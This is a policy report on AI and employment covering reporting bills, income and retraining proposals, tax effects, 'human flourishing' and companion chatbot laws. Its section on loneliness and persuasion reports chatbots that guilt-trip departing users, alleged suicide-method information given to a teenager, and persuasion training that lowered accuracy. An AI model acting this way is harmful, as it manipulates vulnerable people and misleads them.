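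The group in the Stanford study is larger. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in exposed jobs, so the same calculation gives a rise in national unemployment of at most about one percentage point. A rise that large would be noticeable, but it did not happen, partly because less exposed occupations took on more young workers and partly because the ADP figures probably overstate the national shortfall. A benefit that started only when national unemployment jumped would not have helped young people who had to change careers.

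### The Warner-Hawley bill and other reporting

President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, and a government shutdown prevented the October household survey. Private data have filled some of the gap in official figures. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab regularly updates its *Canaries dashboard* from ADP's payroll records, but outsiders can't examine those records, and the series depends on ADP's willingness to supply them.

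Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act on 5 November 2025. Hawley said that AI was already replacing American workers and that experts projected unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent within five years. The evidence since then fits his first claim better than his second. The bill would require federal agencies and major companies to report AI's effects on their jobs to the Labor Department every quarter, and the department would publish the results and report to Congress, according to Warner's office (2025). The reports would cover layoffs, unfilled positions, new hiring and retraining, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Counting unfilled positions is important because the payroll studies found the effect in hiring.

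States already receive notices of large layoffs. Under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, most employers with at least 100 workers must give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. New York has a stricter law, and in March 2025 it began asking employers on its notice form whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the layoff. Employers that answer yes must name the technology, such as AI or robots.

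| Measure | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner-Hawley bill | Federal agencies, publicly traded companies and some private ones | Layoffs, unfilled jobs, hiring and retraining due to AI, every quarter | Labor Department | None in the sponsors' summary | Introduced in November 2025; no public sign by autumn 2026 that it had become law |
| New York layoff notice | Employers with at least 50 full-time workers in the state, before large layoffs | Whether automation was a reason, and which technology | State labour department | Up to $500 a day for failing to give notice, plus back pay for workers | In use since March 2025 |
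| Action Plan's research hub | No new duty on employers | Analysis of data that federal agencies already collect | Labor Department | None | Recommended in July 2025 without a budget or deadline |

Fox News notes that smaller businesses might fall outside the bill's reporting thresholds and that the department would need a way to verify what companies tell it. New York's form has a similar weakness. By early 2026, more than 150 companies had filed notices since the change, and none had blamed automation. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, but companies also have little reason to say it did, because that could anger staff and attract politicians' attention.

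### Can an employer know?

In a simple case, an employer can truthfully say that AI replaced workers. An example is a call centre that receives as many enquiries as before, installs a chatbot that handles a quarter of them, and dismisses a quarter of its agents.

Suppose enquiries also fall by 20 per cent because the company has lost customers. A centre that needed 100 agents would need 80 without the chatbot and 60 with it, so it dismisses 40. If the manager counts the lost customers first, AI accounts for 20 of the 40 layoffs. If she counts the chatbot first, it accounts for 25, because the centre would have needed 75 agents had enquiries held steady. Either method is legitimate, so a regulation would have to specify which one to use.

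Many real cases are even less clear. A company may cut staff to pay for data centres, or because its directors expect AI to do the work next year. It may move the work to a contractor that uses AI. For unfilled positions, a company would have to count the jobs it might have advertised if AI did not exist, which personnel files do not record.

Employers also have reason to exaggerate AI's role, because blaming AI can make layoffs caused by falling sales or earlier overhiring look like modernisation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. He invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in clearing AI of blame. Even so, a count based on employers' explanations could be too high at companies that want to impress investors and too low at those that fear a backlash.

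Until budget cuts ended its mass-layoff programme in 2013, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked employers why they had made large layoffs, and automation was one of the reasons they could give. Employers rarely chose it, although economists generally think that automation removed many factory jobs in those years. Firms that automate often cut jobs gradually by not replacing people who leave, and a survey of layoffs does not count those losses.

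Asking employers for facts would be more reliable than asking for reasons. They know how many people they employ in each occupation, how old those people are, how many they hired last quarter and which AI systems they pay for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal source would be frequent records for every worker in the country, with age and occupation. Employers already report nearly every worker's pay to their state each quarter for unemployment insurance, but most states don't require them to include occupation. Adding it would burden firms, and economists would still have to work out what caused any change in employment. But officials could see whether junior programmers were disappearing from payrolls across a whole state, including at the small companies that the Warner-Hawley bill might leave out.

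## 2026: proposals for income, training and taxes if AI replaces work

With better statistics, officials could see that jobs were disappearing, but not whether new ones would replace them. If new jobs come, displaced workers will need money and training until they find other work. If demand for human work falls permanently, many households will lose their main source of income. Companies, senators and economists have proposed remedies for both problems, but several would work for only one.

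### Two diagnoses

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) quantifies both possibilities but does not estimate how likely either is. In its transition scenario, AI eliminates one kind of job after another while new kinds appear. Unemployment ends up one percentage point higher than it would otherwise be, and labour force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) one point lower. About 3 million people are affected at any given time, more than the number who lost manufacturing jobs in the China shock of the 2000s.

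In their scenario of lasting displacement, over 30 years unemployment rises by two percentage points and labor force participation falls by four. The economy grows faster, but all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population.

An insurance clerk who loses a $60,000 job to AI would typically get about half her pay, up to a cap, from unemployment insurance for 26 weeks. If she then finds a job at $40,000, wage insurance that covers half the difference would pay her $10,000 a year for a limited time, usually two years. But if no employer will hire her even after retraining, her unemployment benefit runs out and wage insurance pays nothing. She would then need an income that doesn't depend on having a job, or a job that the government pays for.

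Governments can choose the wrong policies if they mistake a temporary shock to employment for a lasting one, or the reverse. Anthropic (2026) warns that some measures for a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by tying income more closely to employment. A universal basic income (UBI) would be a very expensive response to a temporary shock, because most of the money would go to people who still had jobs.

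### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its Economic Policy Framework for the United States in June 2026. It starts with preparations the company thinks are worthwhile in any case: better statistics, including compulsory reports from AI companies, a small government unit to track AI's effects, and modern computer systems for unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, many states took months to pay emergency extensions of unemployment benefits. The other measures depend on how high unemployment rises.

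| Tier | Unemployment | Main measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 per cent, with rapid turnover in jobs | Investment accounts for all | Wage insurance, training grants, job matching, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff |
| 2 | About 10 per cent | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically | Help for the hardest-hit industries, and monthly payments to people who have exhausted their benefits or cannot find a first job |
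| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support | New taxes, public spending on care and community work, and possibly UBI or a public wealth fund |

The investment accounts would build on those the federal government already opens for newborns. Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults and to workers in occupations exposed to AI, let people withdraw money to retrain or move, and allow the accounts to hold shares in AI companies. The accounts would take a long time to grow substantially, since at a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,600 in ten years and $2,400 in 18. Anthropic accepts that they would not cushion near-term losses, but argues that the government has to open them early if they are to matter later.

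The payments for people who can't find a first job are important because ordinary unemployment insurance requires a work history, and the payroll evidence points to reduced hiring of young people. In the second tier, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives to slow how quickly firms replace workers, provided they applied to every firm. A company that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals.

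In the third tier, benefits would gradually converge on a common floor instead of depending on each person's old wage. Anthropic names possible taxes, including a higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes and levies on AI use, but doesn't yet recommend any of them. The boundary of this tier is also unclear, because an unemployment rate of 20 per cent would exceed the American peak of just under 15 per cent in 2020 but not the peak of about 25 per cent in 1933.

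Anthropic gave no cost estimates, but the cost of the second tier can be roughly calculated. If unemployment rose from 5 to 10 per cent in a labour force of 170 million, 8.5 million more people would be unemployed. Paying each of them $2,000 a month would cost about $200 billion a year, not counting the other measures. Anthropic is contributing $200 million for research on promising policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

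### OpenAI's list

OpenAI published its own proposals in April, and its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists them in a line or two each. In several, the company assumes that income will shift from workers to owners. It proposes shifting taxation towards capital and "AI-driven gains", and setting up a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a share of AI-driven growth. The Decoder reports that the full paper also suggests higher capital gains taxes for top earners and trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay.

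Other proposals would help with a transition. Health, pension and training benefits would follow workers from job to job, and cash, training and wage insurance would expand automatically when disruption passed preset thresholds. OpenAI also wants more jobs in care, education and community services, which might suit either diagnosis.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The company left much of the detailed work to others, and in August it chose 14 projects to share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its own models. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes three projects that bear directly on jobs and taxes. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will link signs of disruption to policies prepared in advance. The Progressive Policy Institute will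 design "livelihood insurance" that starts when an occupation changes broadly. The Tax Foundation will compare ways of raising revenue as income shifts. The results are due in 2027, so none of this work has yet shown how much the proposals would cost.

### Proposals from Washington

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, announced a plan called AI for America in September 2025. Leading AI companies would pay into an AI Horizon Fund. According to Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI*, the fund would support union apprenticeships, a safety net for displaced workers, and energy and water systems. *Kelly Releases AI for America*, from the senator's office, predicts up to 12 million "job transitions" by 2030, which places Kelly closer to the transition diagnosis. Kelly's announcement gave no tax rate or target amount, so we can't tell how many workers the fund could support, or how much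 would remain for them after spending on power lines.

Senator Bernie Sanders expects much heavier losses. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate labour committee published a report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They reached that figure by asking ChatGPT to assess job descriptions. This is weak evidence, because a model's estimate of what it could do doesn't show what employers will do. The staff recommended a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on automation, and giving workers shares and board seats in large companies. These measures would spread work and profits more widely even if the job estimate were far too high.

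In 2026 Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Fortune (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the targets. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* describes a seven-member commission that would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that hurt the public. Sanders wanted people to have "the ability to stand up and say no", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

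The fund would do more for public control than for household income. If the companies were together worth $3 trillion, a half stake would be worth about $4,400 per American. A 4 per cent return would pay each person around $180 a year. Paying everyone $12,000 a year at that return would require a fund of about $100 trillion. The commission could also face a conflict of interest, because blocking a risky but profitable product would reduce the public's returns.

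Other senators put forward less sweeping plans. Ron Wyden proposed a new excise tax and different tax treatment of data centres, with some of the revenue going to displaced workers. Elizabeth Warren wanted to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which does not tax AI companies directly.

The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, treats workers mainly as a source of national strength. *Building talent and institutional readiness*, by its commission on AI, calls for developing American talent from school onwards, attracting foreign researchers and adapting the existing workforce. The commission considers community colleges and vocational education essential because leading universities can't train enough people, and it wants workers to be fluent in AI as well as literate. In a 2025 survey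 it cites, 59 per cent of recent graduates found it "very challenging" to get a full-time entry-level job, and training will not help them if those jobs are disappearing.

### The companies' interest in the remedy

AI companies have a financial stake in who pays, because a levy on tokens (the units of text in which they measure use) falls on their own products, while a capital gains tax falls on investors throughout the economy. Anthropic's framework mentions a token levy only among candidates for the third tier, whereas the government would pay for wage insurance from the start. In October 2025, Anthropic published an earlier list of outside ideas, not necessarily its own positions, which included taxes on automation in a more moderate scenario. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei has since suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could help finance a basic income.

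OpenAI's "Right to AI" would treat affordable access to AI as essential infrastructure. If governments subsidised that access, OpenAI would probably be one of the sellers. Accounts holding AI shares could also benefit AI companies by giving millions of voters a reason to oppose rules that reduce the companies' profits.

Anthropic has said it is willing to pay its fair share and wants reporting duties that would apply to itself. In *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, Windfall Trust, a research group that later won an OpenAI grant, suggests a way to test whether Anthropic's framework is a credible commitment or "cheap talk". The test is whether the company shares equity with the public if it sells shares on the stock market. Anthropic had not promised to do so.

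### What retraining has achieved

The closest precedent for helping workers through an economic shock is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme Congress created in 1962 for Americans who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It has paid for up to three years of training, extended unemployment benefits for people in training, and offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over. Its authorisation has lapsed, and people who lost their jobs after June 2022 can't join.

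Evaluations of TAA have produced conflicting results. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar workers who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Participants earned less at first because many were in training, but in the fourth year they were still earning about $3,300 less than the comparison group. They may have had worse prospects to begin with, in ways the records didn't capture.

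The economist Benjamin Hyman found a fairer comparison. Federal investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified, and some approved far more cases than others. Because cases went to investigators almost at random, he could compare workers who got a lenient investigator with workers who got a strict one. Workers whose cases were approved earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had faded by the end. Dynan and colleagues report that Hyman thought the gain faded because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. If so, rapid progress in AI could make the benefits of retraining fade sooner.

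The wage insurance part has worked fairly well. Hyman and two colleagues found that eligible workers had substantially higher employment and earnings in the short run. An earlier study found that their long-run earnings were not notably different, so there is little sign that the payments trapped people in bad jobs. Anthropic cites American evidence that the scheme pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Glenn Hubbard, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, and Luke Pardue of the Aspen Economic Strategy Group want to bring back wage insurance and expand it. They argue in a commentary in Mint that strict eligibility rules kept its use low.

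Federal job training has a weaker record. In the early 2010s Mathematica randomly assigned about 36,000 applicants in 28 local areas to basic services, basic services plus individual help from staff, or both plus money for training. Individual help raised earnings modestly, but access to training money added no detectable gain within 30 months. Training takes people out of work for a while, so a longer study might have found better results.

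Programmes tied to particular industries have done better. In randomised trials that Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed, they raised earnings by more than 10 per cent in the year after training. The programmes screened applicants, taught skills that local employers wanted and helped trainees with practical problems. That success may be hard to repeat if many occupations lose jobs at once. A city with 1,000 vacancies for medical technicians has room for 200 trainees, but not 10,000. Screening would also exclude many of the people who most needed help.

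Job losses from AI would probably be less concentrated in particular towns than those from the China shock, but displaced workers would have to compete with people from several other shrinking occupations. Even when local employment recovered from Chinese competition, most of the new jobs went to newcomers rather than to people who had lost work. Similarly, telephone operators replaced by mechanical switching tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

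### What cash has achieved

OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the largest recent American trial of unconditional cash. From late 2020, 1,000 randomly selected people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

In the first results, published in 2024, recipients of the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to participate in the labour market. Their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, but they received $11,400 a year more in payments, which left them almost $10,000 a year better off.

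The trial is good evidence that a temporary payment of this size doesn't make most recipients stop working. It is weaker evidence about a permanent income for people without jobs. Recipients knew the money would end, so they had reason to keep their jobs, and employers were still hiring. There were also too few recipients to affect rents or wages, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund the experiment. A lasting shortage of work would make lower labour supply less of a problem and cost a much bigger one. Dynan and her co-authors calculate that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest.

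A public jobs programme could cost less than paying every adult, because it would pay only people who wanted work. In a survey that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39 per cent of Americans preferred guaranteed public jobs if AI did almost all paid work, while 31 per cent preferred a monthly payment to every adult. The two main job programmes of the 1930s each employed about 3 million people in a labour force of about 50 million. Construction needs more skill and equipment now than it did then, so the economists suggest jobs caring for children and older people instead. But care requires patience and trust, and some displaced office workers would not be good at it.

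### Why a shift to capital shrinks the tax base

Governments tax wages more heavily than most income from capital, so a fall in the labour share reduces tax revenue relative to output. The calculation is simple:

revenue share = labour tax rate × labour share + capital tax rate × (1 − labour share)

Suppose, for illustration, that the tax rate is 25 per cent on labour income and 15 per cent on capital income. If workers receive 60 per cent of national income, revenue is 0.25 × 60 + 0.15 × 40, or 21 per cent of national income. If their share drops to 50 per cent, revenue is 0.25 × 50 + 0.15 × 50, or 20 per cent. National income would then have to be 5 per cent larger to raise the same revenue.

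So a moderate shift doesn't ruin the government's finances if AI also makes the economy much larger. With output 35 per cent larger, revenue would equal 27 per cent of the original output, up from 21 per cent. The government has trouble if growth is lower than expected, or if the cost of supporting displaced workers grows faster than revenue. Displacement could hold back growth, because people who lose their wages spend less. Anthropic's model of AI's economic effects leaves out this possible fall in demand, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out.

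Dynan and her colleagues estimate how much the tax difference affects federal debt. They put the tax rate on the extra capital income from AI at about 15 per cent, compared with an average federal tax rate of 25.9 per cent for the richest fifth of households. With lasting displacement of workers, federal debt after 30 years would be lower than currently projected by 49 per cent of GDP. If the same extra income went to both labour and capital, it would be lower by 94 per cent of GDP.

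In the simple example, raising the capital rate from 15 to 17 per cent would restore revenue to 21 per cent of output. But higher capital taxes can discourage investment, and investors can move money abroad unless other countries raise their taxes too. A tax on consumption would reach owners when they spend their gains, though lawmakers would need to exempt some spending to protect poorer households. Taxing only AI companies is less precise than it sounds, because legislators would have to decide whether a bank that builds its own models is an AI company, and what part of its profits comes from those models.

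Public ownership avoids some of these problems, since companies have no reason to hide profits from their shareholders. It is also harder for a later Congress to undo than a tax rate. But the government would bear investment losses, and politicians might use its shareholder votes to favour allies.

### Choosing what sets off a benefit

The United States already has an automatic trigger that extends unemployment insurance in states where unemployment is high, under the Extended Benefits programme of 1970. The standard rule requires that the rate among insured workers reach 5 per cent and be at least 20 per cent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. The comparison with earlier years suits temporary recessions, but in a lasting slump it can end the extension while people are still out of work. A state whose rate stayed at 8 per cent for three years would fail the test because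 its rate would no longer be rising.

Anthropic would make extensions uniform across states. It would use unemployment as the main trigger for its whole framework, because the rate is published often and widely understood. But in Dynan and colleagues' worst scenario, unemployment rises by only two points although 6 per cent fewer people have jobs, because most of the people who would have held those jobs stop looking for work. That would raise the rate from the 4.2 per cent recorded in June 2026 to 6.2 per cent, much closer to Anthropic's first tier than its second. Anthropic also wants officials to watch participation, wages and the labour share, but doesn't give levels at which these should trigger a measure. Windfall Trust suggests that hiring and participation might be better indicators.

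Different measures need different indicators.

| Indicator | What it can detect | What it can miss | Measure it could set off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Widespread layoffs | People who stop looking or take worse jobs | Longer unemployment benefits |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 in work | Layoffs and people giving up | Young people who never start, and falling pay | Payments after benefits run out |
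| Hiring of people under 25 | Fewer first jobs | Losses among older workers | Support for first-time job seekers |
| Employment in an occupation | A collapse in one kind of work | Small losses across many occupations | Retraining or livelihood insurance |
| Capital's share of income | Gains going mainly to owners | Job losses without higher profits | Public purchases of shares |

Eligibility for benefits shouldn't require proof that AI caused the job loss. Unemployment insurance pays whatever the reason for a layoff, whereas Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) required proof that trade was responsible. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises OpenAI for repeating TAA's narrow eligibility by proposing extra help for "industry-specific displacement". An accountant at a hospital and an accountant at a software company could lose the same work but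 receive different help.

The law also needs a rule for ending payments. If they start when a three-month average passes 6 per cent and stop as soon as it drops below 6, they could switch on and off repeatedly. Stopping them at 5 per cent instead would prevent this, but they would last longer. Taxes are harder to automate because companies could shift profits before a known threshold is reached, and Congress might repeal the trigger once investors realised the tax was coming.

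### Acting before the losses are visible

The best argument for waiting comes from Anthropic economist Peter McCrory, who wrote in July 2026 that the company did not yet see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Fortune (2026) noted that job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people. If Congress acts now, it could easily spend heavily on the wrong problem. Dynan and her co-authors accept that waiting would let lawmakers direct help to the harms that appeared.

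They also point out that much of the policy debate about the China shock began after the damage was entrenched. If AI sends most new income to a small group of owners, they may gain enough political influence to stop Congress from taxing them later. This is a reason to settle taxes and ownership early, even though the evidence for such a shift in income is weaker than the evidence of reduced hiring. A law that took effect only when capital's share of income passed a set level would cost little if the shift never came.

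The economists suggest starting with a small, modernised version of TAA and modest public purchases of shares, which Congress could expand quickly. They think the costs might be small but did not estimate them. Critics could answer that generous benefits discourage people from looking for work and that small programmes tend to grow. Research on past recessions somewhat weakens the first objection, because it found that longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage job searches. But small programmes can also lapse. Congress let TAA close to new workers in 2022, so a modest programme begun in 2027 might no longer exist when people needed it.

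## 2025 and 2026: human flourishing as an aim of policy

Income support can replace a worker's lost pay, but not her colleagues, her routine or her sense of being useful. Some policy writers call the larger aim of protecting these things too "human flourishing", a term that Executive Order 14179 uses but does not define. They use it in three main senses. Some mean abundance, such as cures for diseases and faster economic growth. Religious and conservative writers more often mean dignity, including protection from machines that manipulate people. Others mean having a purpose and a say in the decisions that shape one's life. These aims can conflict. For example, an app that keeps a lonely man talking to it for ten hours a day may sell well and add to economic output, but leave him less time to meet people.

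### Abundance and the Launch Sequence

The Institute for Progress' *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of essays begun in August 2025, proposes projects based on the idea of abundance. By May 2026 it included ten to speed up science and seven to strengthen security. In the foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that companies will neglect some of AI's most valuable uses because they can't profit from them. Examples include testing treatments that nobody can patent and automatically repeating published experiments to check their results.

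They also think the order of inventions matters. A model that can help design a virus is less dangerous if a system for detecting new viruses already exists. They want the United States to steer AI towards a path that "enables — rather than smothers — human flourishing", and they give China's use of AI for mass surveillance as an example of the wrong path. Their idea of flourishing therefore includes some political freedom as well as wealth and health.

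They offer four principles:

- Use the "jagged frontier", their term for AI's uneven progress. AI advances fastest where data is plentiful and answers are easy to check, as in programming, and more slowly where each experiment takes years, as in particle physics. Officials can use this pattern to predict where new benefits and threats will appear first.
- Count the cost of stalled progress. The global health grant-maker Jacob Trefethen lists medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, that could together save about 3.6 million lives a year but probably won't be available within five years.
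- Redesign scientific institutions. Researchers can wait 20 months for a grant, and those who lead projects spend almost half their time on grant paperwork. If AI lets them test far more ideas, each month of delay will cost more.
- Adapt to uncertainty while reducing it. The government should measure AI's abilities more closely and put off some expensive defences until AI makes them cheap, but fix slow procurement now so that it can adopt them quickly.

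One of the science projects is Maxwell Tabarrok's million-peptide database. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some of them kill bacteria. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, on a public database that biologists had spent about 50 years filling. Tabarrok wants a comparable database for antibiotics, with laboratories making the peptides and recording which bacteria each one kills. Developers could then train a model to pick out promising peptides that nobody has tested. Drug companies have little reason to pay for this, because a public database would help their rivals equally and doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve, which keeps sales low. Even a good model would only suggest candidates, which would still need years of human trials.

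The Great Refactor, by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, is one of the security projects. Much of the free software that companies and governments rely on is written in C or C++, older programming languages in which a mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Attackers exploit such mistakes, which account for about 70 per cent of the serious flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The project would use AI to harden this code on a large scale. One method is to translate it into Rust, a newer language that prevents most memory errors, then run both versions on the same inputs to check that they behave alike. Volunteers maintain much of this software, so finding people to review the new code could take longer than writing it.

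Both projects would be worthwhile under almost any forecast of AI progress. But Fist and colleagues focus on what society can produce rather than on who receives it, and a new antibiotic helps only the patients who can get it. None of the 17 projects deals directly with jobs or friendships. In January 2026 the Institute for Progress invited further proposals, including ones for adapting institutions to advanced AI.

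### Dignity and protection from manipulation

Two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's main document on AI, in January 2025. *Antiqua et Nova* treats AI as a product of human intelligence, not a form of it, and holds that nobody should misrepresent an AI system as a person. Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, told cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. In a January 2026 message on communications, he warned that overly affectionate chatbots could shape people's emotions and intrude on their private lives.

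Although these statements don't prescribe a particular statute, they offer a reason to legislate that the abundance argument lacks. If respecting dignity means not treating a person merely as a means, a company can wrong a lonely customer by exploiting her loneliness, even if she enjoys the product and pays for it willingly.

Some American conservatives reason similarly. Joel Thayer works on AI at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump's movement. In *AI must serve human flourishing*, he warns that AI could erode people's control over their lives, concentrate power and weaken society. He rejects the idea that the country must choose between innovation and accountability. The emphasis was different in 2024, when the Manhattan Institute wrote that the government should not regulate chatbots for saying "bad" words and should focus on national security and a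 few acute harms.

The deaths of several teenagers who had confided in chatbots made the subject urgent for both parties. One was Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide in 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about methods he used.

### Evidence on loneliness and persuasion

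In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week randomised trial with 981 adults. They assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal tasks or whatever they liked. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The voices seemed to help at first, but their advantage over text faded among heavy users.

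The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use instead of resulting from it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The results support watching heavy users closely, but don't show that limiting their time would make them less lonely.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found in experiments that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In one of their studies, the benefit recurred throughout a week of daily use, but a week is too short to show whether people who use a companion for a year make fewer friends.

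De Freitas and colleagues also studied what companion apps do when users try to leave. In about two in five of the farewells they examined on popular apps, the chatbot used a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Users often stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This finding is more useful to a regulator than the one about heavy use, because it identifies a design choice that a company could remove.

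Surveys suggest that new rules would affect many young people. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* cites a study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 91.7 per cent found the advice helpful, though users can't easily judge whether such advice is sound. In a Chinese survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20 per cent tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred chatting only with AI.

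In December 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published results from experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructing them how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

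A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and others, from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donations are a better test than opinion surveys because donors give something up. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute requested a ban on superhuman persuasion. If "superhuman" means better than human experts, that ban could apply to AI that already exists.

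A law can instead target how a system persuades. The EU's AI Act bans AI that uses deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. This leaves honest persuasion legal, but a regulator has to prove both the technique and the harm.

### Companion chatbot rules in California, Congress and China

California initially tried to regulate emotional manipulation by chatbots, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as the aim of Senate Bill 243. A version before the Senate Judiciary Committee would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Lawmakers later removed that provision. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October,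 concentrates on disclosure, suicide prevention and children. From July 2027, companies must report to the state each year how often they refer users to crisis services, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. That bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Eleven months later he signed Senate Bill 1119, which OpenAI publicly supported. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

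Adam's Law replaces the 2025 rules for children. Companies must establish users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. By default, children can use a chatbot for one hour per session and two hours per day. Companies must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, though some exceptions for memory apply from age 16. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* adds that the law requires independent child safety audits, the first such requirement in the country. A separate law bans toys with built-in chatbots for children under 16 for four years, which gives researchers time to study them.

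The federal GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from using AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026) describes criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others. Medill News Service (2026) reported that all chatbots would have to check users' ages.

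*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the bill would restrict speech, spread intrusive age checks and take the decision away from parents. It argues that AI companions can also serve minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups consider the bill's wording too broad.

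China's rules cover adults too. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services offered to the public that imitate a person's personality and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Companies must not cater to users so much that they cause emotional dependence or damage real relationships. They also must not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

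| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbot companies, for users of all ages | Disclose that users are talking to AI if they might think otherwise; keep a suicide prevention protocol | Lawsuits by people harmed; annual reports | Signed October 2025; Adam's Law replaces its rules for known minors |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Companion chatbot companies, mainly for users under 18 | Age checks or child protections for all; risk assessments; time limits; parental controls | Independent audits and civil liability | Signed 10 September 2026 |
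| Federal GUARD Act | AI companions for minors; some duties for all chatbots | Ban on companions for minors; age checks; disclosure that the chatbot is neither human nor a professional | Includes criminal penalties | Awaiting a Senate vote in late June 2026 |
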